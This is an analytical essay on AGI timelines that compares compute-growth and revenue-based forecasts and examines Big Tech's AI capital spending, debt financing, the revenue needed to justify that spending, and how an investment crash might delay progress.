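Some of the past growth in training compute came from longer training runs rather than more money. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI discussed how longer runs had contributed about 30 percent a year or more. Edelman expected this to stop, because a developer that waits can train with better chips and methods, and because developers can't leave a product unfinished for many months. Without longer runs, she estimated that training compute would grow 2.5- to 3-fold a year instead of fivefold. Part of the expected slowdown would therefore happen even if investors kept paying.

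80,000 Hours argues that AGI will probably either arrive by around 2030 or take much longer. It expects training runs 100 times as large as GPT-4's by 2028, which companies can already afford. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars and might require more chips than factories can make. In one pessimistic case, compute grows only about 50 percent a year from 2029, and progress that used to take two years takes three to five.

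That range is close to what the two assumptions about algorithms imply. Suppose compute growth falls from threefold to 1.5-fold a year. Two years of progress would then take 2.9 years if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, and 5.4 years if they slowed in proportion. If the supply of new researchers also runs short, 80,000 Hours expects two years of progress to take five to seven years.

It puts very rough odds of 40 percent on AI with transformative effects within the next few years, 30 percent on a somewhat later arrival before 2036, and 30 percent on everything else. It says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next. The argument doesn't depend on exact odds, though. If the inputs to research grow fastest before 2030, a year before 2030 is more likely to produce AGI than a year after it.

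In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) bases his forecast on revenue instead of benchmarks. His target is the full automation of remote work, and he estimates that people doing such work earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same rate, it would reach that sum in seven or eight years. But he expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. His median forecast for full automation is therefore about 20 years away, with a 30 percent chance that it happens within ten.

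Revenue has grown faster since then. 80,000 Hours estimates that frontier AI brings in around $100 billion a year, and that this revenue grew 3-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold so far in 2026. It would have to grow another 200-fold to reach Erdil's $20 trillion, which would take 4.8 years at 3-fold annual growth or 3.1 years at 5.5-fold. But if the growth rate falls by 30 percent with each doubling, as in Erdil's preferred forecast, it would take about 21 years starting from the lower rate and 14 from the higher one. The timeline therefore depends more on whether growth slows this way than on which of the two rates it starts from.

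Erdil also observed that the industry's revenue had grown only as fast as its compute, staying at about $10,000 a year per H100 equivalent. This still looks roughly right. Dividing $100 billion in revenue by the 16 million H100 equivalents that were probably running at the end of 2025 gives about $6,000, though the $100 billion leaves out revenue from other kinds of AI. If revenue per chip doesn't rise, the industry can reach $20 trillion in revenue only by buying far more chips.

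| Forecast | Date made | Event | Expected date | Treatment of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | Median around 2050 | Assumes a rising budget for the largest training run |
| Erdil | April 2025 | AI can do all remote work | Median around 2045 | Expects revenue growth to slow |
| Whitfill and colleagues | November 2025 | One-month horizon at 50 percent success | 2033 | Uses OpenAI's spending forecasts |
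| Metaculus, a forecasting website | Early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | Median around 2033 | Left to each forecaster |
| 80,000 Hours | October 2026 | AI is better than people at almost all cognitive tasks | More than 50 percent likely by 2035 | Expects compute growth to slow after 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | 2026 | AI is better than experts at almost all cognitive tasks | About 2028–2033 | Expects compute growth to slow gradually |

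The predicted events differ too much for an average of their dates to be meaningful. Several of these forecasters expect compute growth to slow around the end of the decade but still consider AGI by the mid-2030s likely or at least possible.

### Can companies keep paying?

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for data centers with the cash their operations generated. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, more than the $542.9 billion their operations brought in (Murugaboopathy, 2026, *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*). This was the first time that had happened in data going back to 2011.

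The companies have cut share buybacks by 83 percent and turned to outside money. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter. Alphabet raised $29 billion by borrowing and about $12.4 billion by selling shares. 第一财经's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026) attributes part of Alphabet's negative cash flow to a growing inventory of its own AI chips and a $5.2 billion European fine, rather than to data centers.

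NDTV Profit reports a projection by ICICI Bank that shows how quickly this has changed:

| Period | Capital expenditure as a share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|
| 2018–2021 | A little over a third |
| 2022–2025 | 45% |
| 2026 | 90% |
| 2027 | 104% |

An analyst projects that the four largest companies will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). The $1.8 trillion figure looks too low, because the companies' forecasts for 2026 and Fitzgerald's estimate for 2027 already add up to more than $1.7 trillion. The rating agency S&P expects negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and a recovery by 2029, according to 第一财经.

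Investors have started to object. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 percent after its October results, the largest one-day drop since the company went public, though disappointing advertising revenue probably contributed. Mediafax's *„Cash is king” în cursa AI* (2026) reports that Oracle's shares rose almost 11 percent after it announced plans to limit outside financing. If this continues, executives will have a reason to slow down well before lenders refuse them money.

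Analysts expect spending to grow more slowly even without a crash. newmoney's *Goldman Sachs* reports that the bank expects capital expenditure by five American companies to grow by almost 100 percent in 2026, 54 percent in 2027 and 12 percent in 2028. ICICI Bank expects it to stay at about $1.2 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030. If a dollar buys 30 percent more compute each year, purchases of compute would grow about 1.5-fold in 2028 on Goldman's figures, and about 1.3-fold a year in 2029 and 2030 on ICICI's.

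### Whether revenue can catch up

Customers may pay for the next round of investment, which is the best reply to worries about funding. In the year to the third quarter, cloud revenue grew 39 percent at Amazon, 48 percent at Microsoft and 103 percent at Google. Anthropic's revenue in that quarter was also well above its spending on compute and infrastructure.

赵, in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, describes Goldman Sachs's estimate of the revenue six companies need from the roughly $1.73 trillion they are investing in 2026 and 2027. A 15 percent return would require about $1.42 trillion in revenue between 2028 and 2030, or roughly $470 billion a year. Even a zero return would require $920 billion over those three years to cover running costs and equipment depreciation.

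By mid-2026, customers had signed contracts worth $1.69 trillion with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These contracts would more than cover the required amount, but a large share of their value comes from a few AI developers that depend on investors to pay their bills. If investors stopped funding those developers, the cloud companies could lose revenue just when they needed it to repay their own debts.

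The calculation also assumes that chips remain useful for five years. About $1.21 trillion of the investment goes to computing equipment, so if chips remained useful for only three years, wear and obsolescence would cost about $160 billion more per year.

Newmoney reports a Goldman estimate that users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for everyone in the chain to earn good returns. Today's frontier AI revenue of around $100 billion would reach that level in 2.1 years if it tripled annually, and in 3.3 years if it doubled. The difference matters because companies have to repay debt and replace old chips however fast revenue grows. But NDTV Profit reports that around 80 percent of the bonds have terms of more than five years, so the companies could survive a few disappointing years more easily than if they had to refinance every year.

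### What would survive a crash

If outside financing disappeared, the five companies in Murugaboopathy's analysis could still spend what their businesses earn. Based on the first nine months of 2026, that is about $720 billion a year before dividends, close to what they spend now. They would lose the growth in spending that analysts expect in 2027, but they could keep building unless their earnings fell too.

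Developers that depend on investors would have to cut more. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho's estimates for GPT-5 imply that OpenAI would have had to cut its research and development by 60 percent to fund it with the money left after paying for inference. Serving users earns money immediately, so a company under pressure would probably keep doing that and run fewer experiments. Neolabs would be in the most danger because most of them have nothing to sell, and much of the work on alternatives to language models would be at risk because they do it.

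If funding fell, existing equipment would keep running. Fitzgerald counts more than $2 trillion in lifetime capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. Chips lose value faster than the railways and fiber-optic cables left by earlier investment booms, but at the recent rate of improvement, a three-year-old chip still does nearly half as much work per dollar of purchase price as a new one. Surviving developers could also rent bankrupt companies' chips cheaply.

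Trained models, published methods and researchers' knowledge would remain as well. Anyone can download models that trail the best closed ones by a few months. Researchers might move to Google or Meta, to universities or out of AI, and their leaving AI would slow progress the most.

To roughly estimate the time lost, suppose the world's stock of compute has just tripled in a year, from 1 unit to 3, because companies bought 2 units. Spending then falls by half and stays there for two years, while chips become 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Companies buy 1.3 units in the first year and 1.7 in the second. If nobody retires old chips, the stock still doubles to 6 units over the two years.

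Without the crash, compute would have grown ninefold over the two years, to 27. If progress depends on the growth of compute, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the two years with the crash would yield about eight months of progress at the earlier pace, a delay of 16 months. If algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, the delay would be about eight months.

The real loss could be larger, because compute would not start tripling again as soon as confidence returned. That would require spending to rise more than fivefold in a single year. The loss could also be smaller, since most forecasters don't expect compute to keep tripling even if funding holds up.

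The internet's history gives some support to the view that a crash would slow AI without ending it. The dot-com crash ended the industry's fastest growth, but by Erdil's estimate, internet companies' yearly revenue still rose more than tenfold, from $800 billion in 2000 to just under $10 trillion today. That growth took a quarter of a century, however, and a similar slowdown in AI would greatly delay AGI if AGI needs far more compute than developers now have.

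### Is investment evidence that AGI is near?

Sarma and colleagues consider present spending a stronger signal than that of earlier booms because it is much larger. They cite Cyc, an attempt to give a computer common sense by entering knowledge by hand, as the most ambitious project of the 1980s expert-system boom. It received about $500 million over ten years. But they also see a circularity in the evidence. The companies that invest most also make some of the boldest forecasts, and an executive who has committed $200 billion has a strong incentive to say that it will pay off.

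How strongly the spending suggests that AGI is near depends on how likely companies would be to spend as much if AGI were far away. Suppose someone gives AGI within five years a 20 percent chance before considering investment, and sees a 90 percent chance that companies would spend this much if it were that close. If they see only a 10 percent chance of such spending when AGI is further away, their estimate for AGI within five years rises to 69 percent. If they see a 60 percent chance of it, their estimate rises only to 27 percent.

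The higher probability seems more realistic. Goldman's calculation requires revenue of about $470 billion a year, less than 3 percent of the $20 trillion that Erdil associates with automating remote work. Cloud computing and useful but limited AI could plausibly earn that $470 billion. A company can therefore justify most of its spending without believing in AGI, and fear of falling behind a rival could explain some of the rest.

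Share prices don't suggest that investors expect AGI soon either. newmoney reports that the typical AI infrastructure company traded at about 22 times its expected yearly earnings in September 2026, down from 32 times in April, even though those months included some of the fastest progress in AI so far. Investors may be wrong, though, or they may expect competition or taxes to take most of the profits from AGI.

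A crash in AI investment could follow from high interest rates, a conflict over Taiwan or one company's bad debts, and would then be weak evidence about how hard AGI is. It would be stronger evidence if investors left because larger budgets had stopped producing better models.

On Metaculus, the median forecast date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and mid-2026, even though capital expenditure rose steeply. That question requires a single system to pass a fixed set of tests, including a form of the Turing test and an old video game, and more investment does little to bring the date forward if nobody runs them. Over the longer term, the Metaculus median for a more demanding version of AGI moved earlier, from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues.

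The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts in 2026. 80,000 Hours reports that the group now expects an "automated coder" around 2027 to 2030, and AI that surpasses experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years later. The group estimates that AI tools have already made programmers at AI companies about twice as productive, and would make them 20 times as productive in 2028 if the trend continued. Its forecasts assume that the growth of compute will slow, so its confidence comes more from what AI systems can already do for researchers than from the size of AI budgets.
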